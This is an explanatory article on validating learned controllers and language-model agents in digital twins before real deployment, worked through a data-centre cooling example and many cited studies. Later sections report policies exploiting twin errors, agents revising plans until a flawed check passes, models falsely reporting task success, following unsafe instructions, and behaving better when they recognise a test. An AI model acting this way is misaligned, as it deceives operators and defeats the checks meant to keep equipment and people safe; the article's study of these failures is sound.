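The weights are the weakest point. If the candidate is 5% more likely than the baseline to choose each logged action, the ratio is 1.05 at every step, which compounds over 288 steps to 1.05²⁸⁸, or about 1.3 million. A single day with that weight could dominate the estimate. Ratios above and below 1 usually partly offset each other, but even if they typically differ from 1 by only 6%, about 7% of days will end with a weight above the cap of 2.72.

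Dejavu's proof assumes that no weight reaches the cap. When one does, the test underestimates the candidate's cost, which makes an unsafe candidate look safer. The operator can detect this from the average weight, which should be exactly 1. After capping, it was 0.98 on IcyLake, 0.92 on PointGoal and 0.80 on HalfCheetahVelocity, so the assumption did not fully hold on any of them. If the missing 20% on HalfCheetahVelocity were spread evenly over the run, the test could underestimate the cost by up to 20, when the limit is 5. The actual maximum is lower, because the missing share grows during a run and discounting makes later steps count less. Still, the proof alone doesn't establish that these policies were safe. The evidence for that comes from the paper's separate measurements of their true cost.

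The method also needs overlap: the baseline must sometimes take every action the candidate might take. A conventional controller always gives the same output for the same readings, so its logs contain no information about any other choice. The hall's operator would have to add small random changes to the baseline's settings and record the probability of each. If the resulting fan speeds never went below 75%, a candidate that runs the fans at 53% would still be untestable. The operator could reach 53% only through a series of policies that each run the fans slightly slower than the last, with a separate test for each.

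The proof requires that nobody use data from the current baseline to train or choose the candidate. A continuously updated twin violates this requirement, because the twin learns from those data and the candidate trains in the twin. The operator could avoid this by freezing the candidate and testing it only on days logged afterwards. But each rejected candidate would then require new logs, and the operator would lose the benefit of reusing old ones.

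Dejavu also treats logged runs as independent samples from a system that doesn't change, but consecutive days in the hall are not independent. Tangri and Calliess acknowledge that many real systems run without resets and change over time, and leave both problems to future work. The certificate also covers only the average cost, so many days could still fail.

### Measuring the gap and adding it as a margin

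Some engineers measure the sim-to-real gap on the hardware and require the policy to pass in simulation by at least that margin. Akella, Ubellacker and Ames (2022), in *Test and Evaluation of Quadrupedal Walking Gaits through Sim2Real Gap Quantification*, did this for a four-legged robot, the Unitree A1. They score each run by how far it stays from breaking its requirement. They then search for the test condition with the lowest simulated score and for the condition where real and simulated scores differ most. The lowest simulated score minus the largest difference is a lower limit for the real score.

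If the hottest inlet in the twin always stays at least 2.5 °C below the limit, and the twin's error never exceeds 0.8 °C, the real inlets stay at least 1.7 °C below the limit. It is hard to know whether the search has found the largest error. Akella's team proves that the search comes close with high probability, but the proof requires a known bound on how irregularly the scores can change between test conditions. The result also covers only the average score in the worst condition, so a single unlucky run can still fail.

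In *Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification*, Akella, Ubellacker and Ames (2022) measured the gap after a single time step instead. They sent small wheeled robots to random positions, gave them random commands, and compared their movements with the predictions of a simple model. They took the largest error in 600 trials as the margin. The formula used for simulated runs without a failure then gives 95% confidence that at least 99.5% of further errors from the same distribution will be smaller. A set of 2,400 measurements agreed with this. For a four-legged robot, they made 100 measurements, which supports 97% at the same confidence.

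They then added a random disturbance of up to this size to every simulated step and tuned the controllers until they passed at least 99% of simulated scenarios, again with 95% confidence. The finished controllers completed all 40 randomised tests on the wheeled robots and all 10 on the four-legged one. These results are encouraging, but they are compatible with failure rates of up to 7% on the wheeled robots and 26% on the four-legged one.

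The margin for one step doesn't guarantee a whole run. The simulated scenarios lasted up to 200 steps. If each step independently has a 99.5% chance of staying within the margin, the chance that all 200 do is 37%. Real errors can also push in the same direction at every step, which random disturbances almost never do.

*Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* describes a margin that varies with the state and the action, which avoids the needless caution of a uniform margin. The paper also shows why such a margin has to allow for randomness. With an earlier method that ignored it, 44 of 1,000 runs of a small wheeled robot ended in a collision. The paper measures the gap between a mathematical model and a more detailed simulator, so the method still needs a test on hardware.

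Random commands are harmless on small robots, but random fan speeds in the server hall would sometimes overheat the servers. A margin measured only at the logged fan speeds would be 0.3 °C, far too small for a policy that runs the fans at 50%.

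## Simulating each action before it is carried out

After release, the operator can use the twin to check each action just before the equipment carries it out. In the server hall, a control loop runs every five minutes. It updates the twin's estimate of the hall's current state from the sensors, simulates several plans for the next hour, and sends the first action of the best safe plan to the equipment. An optimiser, a trained policy or a language model can propose the plans. If the simulation predicts that a plan would raise an inlet temperature above 27 °C, the loop rejects the plan or alters it until it meets the limit. If no plan meets the limit, the loop needs a fallback, such as returning control to the baseline.

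When an optimiser generates the plans, the loop is model predictive control. At each step, the optimiser solves this problem:

maximise r(s₀, a₀) + r(s₁, a₁) + … + r(s₁₁, a₁₁)

subject to sₖ₊₁ = f̂(sₖ, aₖ) and every inlet staying at or below 27 °C

Here s₀ is the estimated present state, r is the reward and f̂ is the simulator's prediction. A safety filter uses similar simulations to check an action the policy has already chosen, and changes the action only if it looks unsafe.

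### What replanning corrects

Suppose the servers heat up faster than forecast, so that an inlet warms by 0.2 °C more in each step than the twin predicts. If the operator carried out a whole hour's plan without new measurements, the prediction would be 2.4 °C off by the end. With replanning, each simulation starts from a measured temperature, so the prediction for the next action is 0.2 °C off.

New measurements correct the simulator's starting state but not its rules. The twin with the fixed air leakage predicts an inlet temperature of 27 °C at 33% fan speed, but the real inlet reaches 39 °C. The next reading will show the overheating, but the simulator will still predict 27 °C for that speed.

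Engineers can make the loop add its latest prediction error to the next prediction. Whether this helps depends on how fast the settings change, because an error measured at one fan speed is a good estimate of the error only at nearby speeds. Suppose the hall settles at its new temperature within one step. If the loop can lower the fan speed by at most two percentage points per step, it starts at 80% and stops at 54%, with the hottest inlet at 26.9 °C. With ten-point steps, it lowers the speed from 60% to 50% on a prediction of 26.3 °C, but the inlet reaches 28 °C. With no limit on the step, it alternates between full speed and about a third of full speed.

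### DCVerse, a cooling controller for data centres

*Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop of this kind for a real data centre's cooling system. The team, from Alibaba and Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, modelled the system in EnergyPlus, a widely used building simulator. The agents set the chilled-water temperature, supply-air temperature and fan speeds, and must keep the server inlets between 18 and 27 °C and the humidity between 30% and 60%.

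Before operation, engineers calibrate the twin and train several reinforcement-learning algorithms in it. They keep the resulting policies in a "policy reservoir". During operation, the software updates the twin from live data and collects a proposed action from the reservoir's policies. It simulates each proposal, and if one breaks a limit, it replaces the proposed action a with the nearest safe one:

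a_safe = the action a′ in the safe set with the smallest distance ‖a′ − a‖

This replacement is called projection. Suppose a policy in the server hall proposes 30% fan speed. The twin with the fixed leakage predicts 27.6 °C, so projection raises the speed to 33%, the lowest speed that passes the check in the twin. The real inlet still reaches 39 °C. When an action has several settings, the result also depends on their units, because the engineer has to decide how many percentage points of fan speed count as much as one degree of water temperature. Zhang and colleagues note that projection can also lower the return, and they recommend screening whole policies in the twin beforehand.

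The software then selects the best action. An engineer can then review the simulated outcome and approve the action, change it or fall back on a conservative policy. The engineer cannot see the twin's errors by looking only at its forecast, but might stop the action anyway if they know that the fans have never run below 80%. However, at one action every five minutes, nobody will review all 288 a day carefully.

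The paper lists the twin's average errors against historical data for six quantities, ranging from 0.50% for the temperature of the returning chilled water to 2.89% for the electricity used by the chilled-water pumps. The six do not include the temperature at the server inlets, where the safety limit applies.

The best policy used 4.09% less electricity than a conventional controller and stayed within the limits 100% of the time. Zhang and colleagues measured both figures in the twin, so the results depend on the twin's accuracy and cannot confirm it. The saving is only about twice the twin's average error of 1.86% for the plant's total power. An error that affects both controllers equally would cancel out, but the learned policies ran the fans more slowly than the conventional controller, so the twin's errors may differ between them. Zhang and colleagues want broader validation in real data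 centres.

### When one twin both trains and judges

In DCVerse, the twin that trained the policies also checks their actions. Suppose the operator of the server hall does the same with the fixed-leakage twin, and training has exploited the twin's error to produce a policy that runs the fans at 33%. Before each action, the check simulates 33% fan speed, gets 27 °C and accepts the action. The policy learned this action because it passes that calculation. The check can still catch an occasional slip, such as a fan speed of 10% after an unusual reading, but it misses actions that the policy learned by exploiting the twin's errors.

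The operator could add a second model, a safety margin or a limit on the sensor readings themselves. The table shows how each would affect the proposal of 33%.

| Check | Result | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Same twin | Predicts 27 °C and accepts; the real inlet reaches 39 °C | Repeats the error from training |
| Second model: a straight line fitted to the logs | Predicts 25.7 °C and accepts | Has no data below 80% fan speed either |
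| Second model: a power law fitted to the logs | Predicts 39 °C and rejects | Works only because its form happens to match the hall |
| Same twin with a margin of 0.3 °C, its largest error in the logs | Raises the speed to 34%; the real inlet reaches 37 °C | The margin reflects errors at familiar speeds |
| Same twin with a margin of 2.7 °C | Raises the speed to 53%; the real inlet reaches 27 °C | The logs give no reason to choose so large a margin |
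| Cut-out on the inlet sensors | Returns control to the baseline at 26 °C | Acts only after the inlet has warmed |

The straight line comes from different software and a different formula, yet it also accepts the action. A second model helps only if it fails in different cases, and separate code does not ensure this. Nuclear engineers have had the same problem with backup computers. According to *GURU* (2026), which proposes a layered control system for critical operations, their main concern about simultaneous failure is software faults shared by every identical copy, and the established defence is to use different designs. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) also recommends using different algorithms or kinds of sensor to reduce shared failures.

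In *TAIL-Safe*, Ahmed and Begum (2026) trained a monitor in a digital twin and tested it on a real robot arm. The arm's policies had learned from human demonstrations to pick up a piece of candy or put an object in a bowl. Ahmed and Begum built a visual twin from 100 photographs and ran about 500 disturbed attempts per task in it, of which about 40% failed. They used these runs to train a neural network to predict whether an action would lead to failure and to adjust the action if so. When objects were moved or turned on the real robot, the policies alone succeeded in 25% and 20% of trials on the two tasks. With the monitor, they succeeded in all 50 trials on each task. (The 25% figure must be approximate, because 25% of 50 is not a whole number.) Fifty successes in 50 trials are still compatible with a failure rate of up to 5.8%, at 95% confidence.

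The twin did not simulate the physics of contact, and it had predicted success for 8% of the grasps that failed in reality. Ahmed and Begum suspect that the monitor predicts success slightly too often near contact. They also trained five copies of the policy and treated disagreement between them as a warning. On recorded attempts, this detected failures barely better than chance, because the copies tended to produce the same wrong action.

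A cut-out that reads the inlet sensors does not depend on the twin, but it protects only the places that have sensors, and it needs something safe to switch to.

### Safeguards with a verified fallback

An action can keep the next state within the limits and still make a later violation unavoidable. For example, an inlet at 26.8 °C may be warming so fast that even full fan speed cannot keep it below 27 °C. Control engineers therefore look for an invariant set, which *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) defines as a set of states that the system never leaves once it starts inside. If the whole set lies within the limits and the controller can always keep the system there, the system stays safe indefinitely. According to *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026), a safety filter consists of a fallback policy that keeps the system in the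 safe set, a monitor that checks whether each proposed action is safe, and a rule for overriding unsafe actions.

In the Simplex architecture, which *GURU* credits to a 2001 paper by Sha, a complex controller normally runs the system, and a decision module switches to a simpler, verified controller when the system nears danger. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) calls a state recoverable if the simple controller, when started from it, keeps every later state within the limits. The system is guaranteed to stay within those limits, whatever errors the complex controller makes, if the switch always happens in a recoverable state and the simple controller and decision module both run correctly. But engineers use a model to work out which states are recoverable, and if the real hall cools more slowly than the model predicts, the switch will come too late. The calculation therefore has to allow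 for the largest error in the model.

The decision module can also hand control back. In *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025), it does so once the system is safe and stable.

Engineers disagree about whether they have to verify the fallback in advance. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes one school that puts most of the verification effort into the fallback and the switch, and another that requires no assumptions about the fallback. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) takes the second view and replaces advance proof with checks during operation. In one of its case studies, neural networks steer groups of F-16 aircraft and occasionally give unsafe commands. The architecture provably prevents collisions, but the proof relies on the model that the checks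 use.

A shield overrides a learned policy's action when that action would lead to unsafe behaviour. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) explains a version called model predictive shielding, which simulates the proposed policy for one interval and a backup policy after that. The shield accepts the proposal if the whole run stays within the limits and ends in a set of states that the system never leaves under the backup policy. Otherwise the backup takes over immediately, which is safe because the previous check showed that the backup works from the present state. A related method, gatekeeper, searches for the latest moment at which the backup can take over, so it interrupts the policy less often.

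Shielding's guarantee holds only if the starting state is recoverable and the simulation of both policies is accurate. The basic form makes no allowance for model error. A shield using the fixed-leakage twin would accept five minutes at 33% fan speed followed by full speed, but the inlet would overheat before the backup started. Other versions estimate how uncertain the model is. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) reports a shield with learned models that prevented every violation in its tests, but only once the models were calibrated.

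A predictive safety filter searches for a backup plan instead of using a fixed backup policy. Among all plans that stay within the limits and end in a small invariant set, it chooses the one whose first action is closest to the action the agent proposed. If such a plan exists at the start and the model is exact, one will exist at every later step, because the filter can continue the old plan and then keep the system in the final set. To allow for model error, engineers tighten the limits along the plan. If the error grows by at most 0.1 °C per step, the plan has to keep the inlets below 26.9 °C after five minutes and below 25.8 °C after an hour. The guarantee holds only for errors up to that size.

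A control barrier function, b, measures how far the system is from the limit. In the hall, b could be 27 °C minus the temperature of the hottest inlet, so b ≥ 0 means the hall is within the limit. The filter accepts an action only if

b(next state) ≥ (1 − α) b(present state)

where α is between 0 and 1. With α = 0.2, an inlet at 25 °C can warm to at most 25.4 °C in the next step and 25.7 °C in the one after. The permitted rise shrinks as the inlet approaches 27 °C, so the inlet never crosses the limit. For this to work, every safe state must have at least one available action that meets the condition. If even full fan speed is too weak on a hot afternoon, b is not a valid barrier function.

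If the model is wrong by up to δ in each step, the distance to the limit, b, can fall to (1 − α)b − δ after one step. Repeating this calculation shows that b never drops below −δ/α. With α = 0.2, an error of 0.1 °C per step can take the inlet at most 0.5 °C over the limit, so the operator can keep the inlet below 27 °C by setting the filter's limit to 26.5 °C. If the error is several degrees per step, the bound is too loose to be useful.

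Control engineers call this kind of bound input-to-state safety. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) built it into a filter for a humanoid robot in *Safety-Critical Whole-Body Control for Humanoid Robots*. In one simulated test, they made the robot's parts 20% heavier than in the controller's model and commanded movements that would drive its hands into its torso. With two standard barrier filters, about half of the collisions still happened. Their filter, which allows for model error, prevented all of them at cautious settings, but at less cautious settings its commands became jerky and some collisions happened.

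Altering an action can also disrupt the policy. In *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (2025), a barrier function often pushed the robot into states unlike its training data, and the policy struggled to recover from them. When a filter instead slowed the robot along its intended path, the task success rate in simulation was 51% higher.

### A filter on a humanoid robot

*Safe Execution of RL Policies via Acceleration-based CBF-QP Constraint Enforcement* (Muraccioli, Cariou and colleagues, 2026) tested a barrier-function filter on a real Unitree H1 humanoid. The robot's walking policy had learned in simulation, through reinforcement learning, to respect limits on joint position and torque. The filter enforced the same limits, along with limits on joint speed and constraints against collisions between parts of the body. The mass in the manufacturer's model differed from the robot's real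 mass by more than 8 kg. The team reduced this mismatch but could not remove it, and used the same imperfect model for training and filtering.

They ran the robot for about a minute in each mode and counted violations per second. The filter came in two versions, one that stays close to the policy's torques and one that stays close to the resulting accelerations:

| | Policy alone | With torque version | With acceleration version |
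|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, all limits | 3.14 | 0 | 0 |
| Real robot, all limits | 10.04 | 0.80 | 1.32 |
| Real robot, torque | 8.97 | 0 | 0 |
| Real robot, joint speed | 1.05 | 0.80 | 1.32 |

The better version reduced violations on the real robot by 92%, but nearly all of the prevented violations were of the torque limit. The filter computes the torque command itself, so it can keep that command within the limit even if its model is wrong. Joint speed depends on how the robot responds, which the filter has to predict. Violations of the speed limit fell by only a quarter with one version and rose with the other. In simulation, where the model was almost exact, both versions prevented every violation.

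Muraccioli and colleagues derive a bound like δ/α for joint speed, which allows some violations when the model is wrong. They also estimate the model's error during operation by comparing expected and measured motion. This estimate lags behind the actual error, and they think the lag when a foot hits the ground contributed to the remaining violations.

On uneven ground in simulation, the limits sometimes conflicted, so no command could satisfy them all. The filter then either damped the joints or went back to the policy's own command, and the guarantee no longer applied. The filter also did not prevent falls, because falling was not among its limits. In 200 simulated trials with an aggressive speed command, both versions eliminated the violations, but every run ended in a fall.

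Other hardware tests found small differences between simulation and reality. *Constrained Whole-Body Tracking for Humanoid Robots* (2026) describes a filter that stayed within its limits in simulation but slightly exceeded them on a Unitree G1 humanoid during fast movements. In *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026), a wheeled robot with a filter avoided obstacles in all ten real trials, compared with seven for the best planner without one. The filter's safety measure sometimes fell slightly below zero, but its map enlarged the obstacles, and this margin prevented collisions. Ten trials are too few to measure how reliable the filter is.

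### Delays and wrong state estimates

The measurements behind an action are out of date by the time it takes effect. Suppose the policy slows the fans and an inlet warms by 0.4 °C a minute. The cut-out is set to 26 °C and reads the sensors once a minute, and the fans need two minutes to restore cooling. An inlet that passes 26 °C just after a reading can therefore warm for three more minutes and reach 27.2 °C. To keep it within 27 °C, the operator would have to set the cut-out to 25.8 °C or lower. If the cut-out stayed at 26 °C but ran only every five minutes, with the rest of the loop, the inlet could reach 28.8 °C. If the inlet warmed by 3 °C a minute, it could reach 35 °C even with readings every minute, so the operator also needs to limit how far the fan speed may drop in one step.

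Simulation also takes time, but this need not be a problem. The full calculation on the H1 took about 0.35 of the 2.5 milliseconds available in each control cycle. With a slower simulator, the loop can first use the actions it has already sent to predict the state when the new action will take effect.

Even a filter with perfect physics can fail if a faulty sensor or an outdated map gives it the wrong starting state. *Humanoid robots for safety-critical electrical switching* (2026) reports that a filter for a robot that operates electrical equipment prevented unintended contact as long as its map matched the scene. When the equipment was turned by 5° in simulation without updating the map, the filter stopped the robot from pressing the switch. That error blocked a useful action, but a wrong map can also hide an obstacle. On the real robot, the measured position also lagged behind the commanded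 one.

The operator can allow for known uncertainty by simulating from the worst state that fits the readings. If the sensors are accurate to within 0.3 °C, each check would start 0.3 °C above the measured temperature. This does not cover a sensor that has drifted by 2 °C, which the operator can find only by comparing it with other sensors.

### Harm after the simulated horizon

Chilled water takes ten minutes to reach the racks, so a check that looks only five minutes ahead would accept any water temperature. Looking further ahead solves this problem, but some harm takes hours to appear.

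Suppose the hall has a tank of cold water. On a hot afternoon, the servers need 1,000 kW of cooling and the running chiller supplies 700. The tank covers the other 300 kW and holds 1,200 kWh, enough for four hours. A second chiller could help, but it takes 90 minutes to start and uses more electricity, so the agent leaves it off. A check with a one-hour horizon accepts this choice for the first three hours. When the simulation first shows an empty tank, the tank has only one hour of cooling left, so the hall is short of cooling for 30 minutes before the second chiller is ready.

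The operator can prevent this by requiring every plan to end in a state from which the fallback works. Here the tank must hold at least 450 kWh at the end of the simulated hour, enough to cover the 90 minutes. With this requirement, the loop starts the second chiller after an hour and a half, while the tank still holds 750 kWh. The final invariant set in shields and predictive safety filters has the same purpose. It lets a short simulation support a claim about all later times, provided the model and the set are correct.

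A short horizon can also make a filter too cautious. Jun and Joa (2026), in *Predictive Safety Filter for Multi-Modal Learned Policies*, simulated a car that had to park among obstacles. In an open layout, with a filter that followed the policy's most likely route, the car reached a parking space in all 50 runs when the filter predicted two seconds ahead, but the runs stalled when it predicted only one second ahead. The simulated car could always stop within a single time step. A real car needs more distance to stop, so its filter has to account for braking.

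A short simulation can miss wear that builds up over months. For example, frequent starts may shorten a chiller's life, but a one-hour simulation doesn't show the damage. The operator can cap the number of starts per day and include that day's count in the twin's state, so that the check rejects any plan that would exceed the cap.

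## Language-model agents that test their plans in a twin

The policies discussed so far turn sensor readings into a few settings that engineers chose in advance. A language model, a neural network that writes text and code, can instead take a request in ordinary words and write its own plan, such as a list of steps, a program or new set-points. The twin runs the plan and returns the outcome as text. If the outcome breaks a limit, the agent revises the plan and submits it again.

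*LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026) describes an agent working on a simulated power grid. The agent disconnected a line, and the simulator calculated that the voltage would be too high at two points in the network. The agent then lowered the generators' set-points and reran the calculation, which showed no violations. *Leveraging LLM Agents and Digital Twins for Fault Handling in Process Plants* (2025) describes a similar design, which sends a corrective action to the plant only after the action has passed a test in simulation.

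The simulator has to determine the outcome because language models are unreliable at doing so. In *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2025), a model's forecast of a small heater's temperature after 30 seconds was 3.3 °C higher than a physics calculation gave. In the simulated robot tasks of *From Language to Action* (2026), every model that failed at least once reported success in some failed trials, and one model reported success in all its trials.

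### From a request to a finished experiment

*Self-Building Labs* (Bai, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) follows a request through to a real chemistry experiment. The agent used the language model GPT-6 Astra, and a person supplied the initial information about the laboratory and approved the plan.

1. The request was to find out how acidity and the ratios of the ingredients affect cadmium sulfide quantum dots, which are tiny light-emitting crystals.
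2. The agent queried the devices with commands that can read their status but not change it. It learned where the plates were, which pipettes and tips were available, and what the plate sealer and optical reader could do, and it adapted the chemistry to them.
3. It wrote a program for the pipetting robot and ran it in a simulator with the same software version as the robot.
4. It froze the reviewed program by recording its hash, a code that changes if anyone alters the file. The gateway in front of the robot rejected any program with a different hash.
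5. Before the run, the agent read the program again and checked that the equipment was ready and idle. It then sent 236 commands one at a time, recording the device's state before each and confirming afterwards that nothing was still moving.
6. A robotic arm took the plate to the sealer and then to the reader, in 19 stages. The agent planned these movements in a digital twin of the laboratory. Cameras and sensors guided the arm when it had to grip or insert the plate with millimetre precision.
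7. The reader kept the plate at 60 °C for eight hours and measured the light from each well. The brightest was in a row at pH 10.

The simulators could catch invalid commands and collisions, but Bai and colleagues warn that chemical hazards and uncertain contact need further checks during the run. Some devices also failed without reporting an error, so the agent could not tell whether they had worked. An operator also cannot rely on the model to refuse a dangerous request. Bai and colleagues cite tests on real robots in which GPT-6 Astra and other models followed unsafe instructions.

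### With and without the simulation step

Unlike the quantum-dot experiment, three robot studies compared results with and without a simulator. In *Verify2Act* (Eze and Crick, 2026), a language model planned how a small arm should move coloured blocks, and a neural network trained on data from a digital twin predicted the result of each plan. *PerceptTwin* (Gauthier, Morin and Paull, 2026) built twins automatically from robots' maps of real scenes and gave the planner up to five rounds of feedback. In *RESET* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026), a language model wrote control programs and revised them in a twin built from one real demonstration.

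| | Eze and Crick | Gauthier and colleagues (GPT-5) | Sun and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Six, such as stacking blocks | Five, such as slicing vegetables | Eight, such as opening a drawer |
| Trials | 60 per method | 25 | 50 layouts per task |
| Success without simulation | 53% | 24% | 27% |
| Success with simulation | 83% | 88% | 97% |
| Where success was measured | Real robot | Twin | Twin |

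In Eze and Crick's test, the arm succeeded in 18 more episodes with the check, but the check directly explains at most four of them. The arm carried out four wrong plans without the check and none with it. The remaining failures were slips while gripping or placing a block, 24 without the check and ten with it. Both versions used the same gripping and placing skills, so either the check favoured plans with easier moves or part of the difference is chance. Even the result for wrong plans is weak evidence, because all four would still fall on the unchecked side about one time in 17 if the check had no effect.

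A poor simulator helped little or not at all. With one that predicts images, the arm again carried out four wrong plans, and with another it carried out three. With the second simulator, 38% of the plans never passed the check, but the arm executed them anyway because the software uses its best plan when it runs out of attempts. Of these unverified plans, 67% succeeded, compared with 59% of the verified ones. Vyas and Mercangöz's design is safer because it hands over to a cautious fallback policy or a person when no plan passes.

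Many of the faulty plans in Gauthier and colleagues' test violated the robot's physical limits. For example, a robot with one arm cannot pick up a mug and then open the fridge. The twin detected such errors with fixed rules, and a separate GPT-5 "judge" compared the scene before and after each plan. In one slicing task, the judge intervened seven times because a knife was too close to a person. After feedback, 22 of the 25 plans succeeded, up from six. But success was measured by the twin's rules, and the planner and the judge used the same model, so they may miss the same errors.

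Sun and colleagues also made their comparison in simulation, but then ran the finished programs on four real robots. Even after practice in the twin, the programs failed in about 20% of 280 trials.

Simulation can also hide the time a language model needs to respond. Vyas and Mercangöz used language models to control two small heaters, one of them cooled by a fan. Their twin paused for 30 seconds while the model planned, but the real heaters kept running, so the temperatures changed while the model was planning from earlier readings. A planning cycle took 34 seconds on average with the real heaters and 12 with the twin. The average temperature error was 1.03 °C on the real heaters and 0.62 °C in the twin. A conventional controller had smaller errors, 0.76 °C on the real heaters and 0.21 °C in the twin.

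### Revising a plan until it passes

An agent that revises its plan after each rejection can end up with a plan that passes only because the twin is wrong. In the server hall, this could take two attempts, because the twin with the fixed air leakage rejects 30% fan speed but accepts 33%, the same unsafe setting that reinforcement learning found over many simulated days.

Letting an agent revise rejected plans weakens the check more the more often its revisions remove the violation only in the twin. Suppose 30% of first plans are unsafe, and the twin catches nine in ten of those and never rejects a safe one. If the operator discards every rejected plan, 3% of requests end in an unsafe action. If the agent instead revises the rejected plans (27% of the total), and a third of the revisions remove the violation only in the twin, another 9% of requests end in an unsafe action. The total is then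 12%, which is lower than the 30% without a check but four times the rate without revision.

As with repeated release tests, the chance that an unsafe plan passes grows with each attempt. If a request has no safe solution and each unsafe plan has an independent 10% chance of passing, there is a 47% chance that at least one of six plans will pass. The operator should therefore limit the number of attempts and record all of them, because a plan that passes on the sixth attempt deserves more suspicion than one that passes on the first.

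Sun and colleagues guard against this by splitting the test conditions into three sets. Their agent studies failures on 20 arrangements of the objects, and a revised program replaces the old one only if it does better on 20 others. The final test is run once, on 50 more. The program also has no access to the code that scores it. That code must still define success correctly. Under a loosely worded definition, a program that knocked a carton flat scored 100%.

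New arrangements cannot reveal an error that they all share, such as a table at the wrong height. When the team deliberately made objects in the twin 10% off in size or the table 2 cm too low, programs that worked perfectly in the correct twin failed every time on several tasks. An agent practising in the faulty twin could learn to compensate for an error that the real table does not have.

A revised plan can also pass the twin's tests but no longer serve its purpose. In *PRISM*, Hsu, Setty and colleagues (2026) use a twin to find collisions, missing plates and movements beyond a robot's reach in laboratory procedures. A language model receives each error in plain English and rewrites the procedure until the twin finds no more. Because the twin does not simulate liquids, chemical reactions or biology, a researcher then checks that the corrections have not spoiled the experiment.

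### Actions the twin does not cover

A cooling policy that adjusts only two settings can be tested in the twin across the full range of their combinations. An agent with access to the building's control software might also stop a pump or move computing jobs to other servers. If the pump also cools the floor above but the twin covers only the server hall, the simulation will show that stopping the pump produces a saving and no harm. The operator can avoid this by blocking every command whose effects the twin does not model, but the agent then loses much of the flexibility that made it attractive.

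Such an agent is also harder to evaluate by counting the tests it passes, because users may later ask for something the tests didn't cover.

*Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (Delley, Coller and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google system called VERID, which runs every block of commands on a copy of the current twin before the equipment may act. In one case, the agent planned to lower eight pipette tips into a trough at once. The simulator rejected the move because the tips span at least 72.0 mm and the trough is 71.2 mm long, and the agent switched to seven tips. However, even a familiar command can have effects that the twin leaves out.

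The twin tracks the volume and height of liquids, but not how they mix or cling to surfaces. In one dilution, dense dye stayed at the bottom of the wells, so each transfer carried forward 68–70% of the dye instead of 50%. In another experiment, dye left inside the tips added 41% to the amount delivered. Both procedures had passed the simulation. A person found the cause of the first error on video, and the agent traced the second with further experiments. The liquids were coloured water, so the errors did no harm, but the same errors with a drug could change the dose.

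### When the agent changes

A language model often runs on its supplier's computers, and the supplier may replace it, whereas an engineer can save an unchanging copy of a trained policy as a file. If the model is replaced, earlier test results describe a different agent, even if the twin and the instructions are the same. A newer model isn't necessarily better at the task. In Vyas and Mercangöz's simulated heater test, GPT-4o had an average error of 0.82 °C, compared with 0.62 °C for the older GPT-3.5.

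An agent that keeps notes can change its behavior even if its model stays the same. In one of Delley and colleagues' experiments, an agent that had to identify mixtures of dyes from camera images finished with an error score of 307. A second agent, given the first agent's notes on what had gone wrong, scored 58 on a new set of mixtures. A wrong note could instead make an agent worse after it has been tested. The AI Sandboxes framework requires a test to identify the exact version of the system, which for such an agent has to include its instructions, tools and notes.

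The operator can avoid some of this by freezing the plan instead of the agent. Sun and colleagues' finished programs run on the robot without calling a language model, so a later model update cannot affect them. Bai and colleagues turn successful laboratory procedures into scripts and bring the agent back only when conditions differ from those the script covers. The agent then writes something new, which the earlier tests did not cover.

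### Whether the agent behaves the same way in the test

All these tests rely on the agent acting in the real system as it did in the twin. A conventional controller gives the same output for the same readings, wherever they come from. A language model also reads device names, instructions and error messages, any of which may reveal that the equipment is simulated. In Bai and colleagues' laboratory, the simulated and real devices accept the same commands at different network addresses, so the address chosen determines which device acts.

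Since 2025, AI developers and outside evaluators have reported that advanced models sometimes recognise when they are being tested. Some models write in their reasoning that a scenario looks artificial, and in some experiments models behaved better when they recognised the test. This evidence comes mainly from conversations and software tasks, and recognition doesn't always change behaviour. None of the laboratory and robot experiments above measured whether the agent could tell the twin from the real equipment or behaved differently in the twin.

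An agent that is more careful in tests than on real equipment would make the measured failure rate too low. An agent that mistakes the real hall for a simulation might try a setting it would otherwise avoid. The operator can make the twin and the real hall harder to tell apart by using the same device names, sensor noise and delays in both. Hsu and colleagues run the same control software in the twin as in the real laboratory and replace only the modules that connect it to the robots. Freezing the plan also helps, because a person can read the finished program and look for instructions that make it act differently on real equipment.

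### What the Digital Twin Consortium asks for

The Digital Twin Consortium, an industry association with over 200 members, published a proposal for governing industrial agents in February 2026. Its authors, van Schalkwyk and Whiteley, in *Digital Twin Consortium Framework for Trustworthy AI Agent Deployment*, list five requirements:

- The operator can restore the complete state in which an agent made a decision.
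- The system's design makes it impossible for an agent to break critical rules.
- A separate component validates every proposed action before execution.
- A full record shows what the agent decided, what alternatives it considered and why.
- A change to a rule reaches all agents at once.

The robot comparisons provide some experimental support for validating plans before execution, although Eze and Crick's results show that validation depends on the simulator. In Delley and colleagues' work, a saved state let the agent resume after a communication failure interrupted an experiment on the fourth dye, without repeating the first three.

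The requirement for unbreakable rules is realistic for commands, but the tests on the Unitree H1 robot showed that it is not always realistic for their results. Software can block every fan speed below 50%, but it needs a model to predict whether an inlet will stay below 27 °C. The proposal does not specify how accurate this model must be. With the fixed-leakage twin, the server hall could meet all five requirements and still overheat.

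The first of ten "laws" in the consortium's proposal also requires the same validated action whenever the operating state is the same. Plans from language models can vary too much to meet this requirement. In Sun and colleagues' tests, three first attempts by the same agent at the same task succeeded in 70%, 0% and 36% of arrangements. A frozen program with a fixed check could meet the requirement, but an agent that writes a new plan for each request probably could not.

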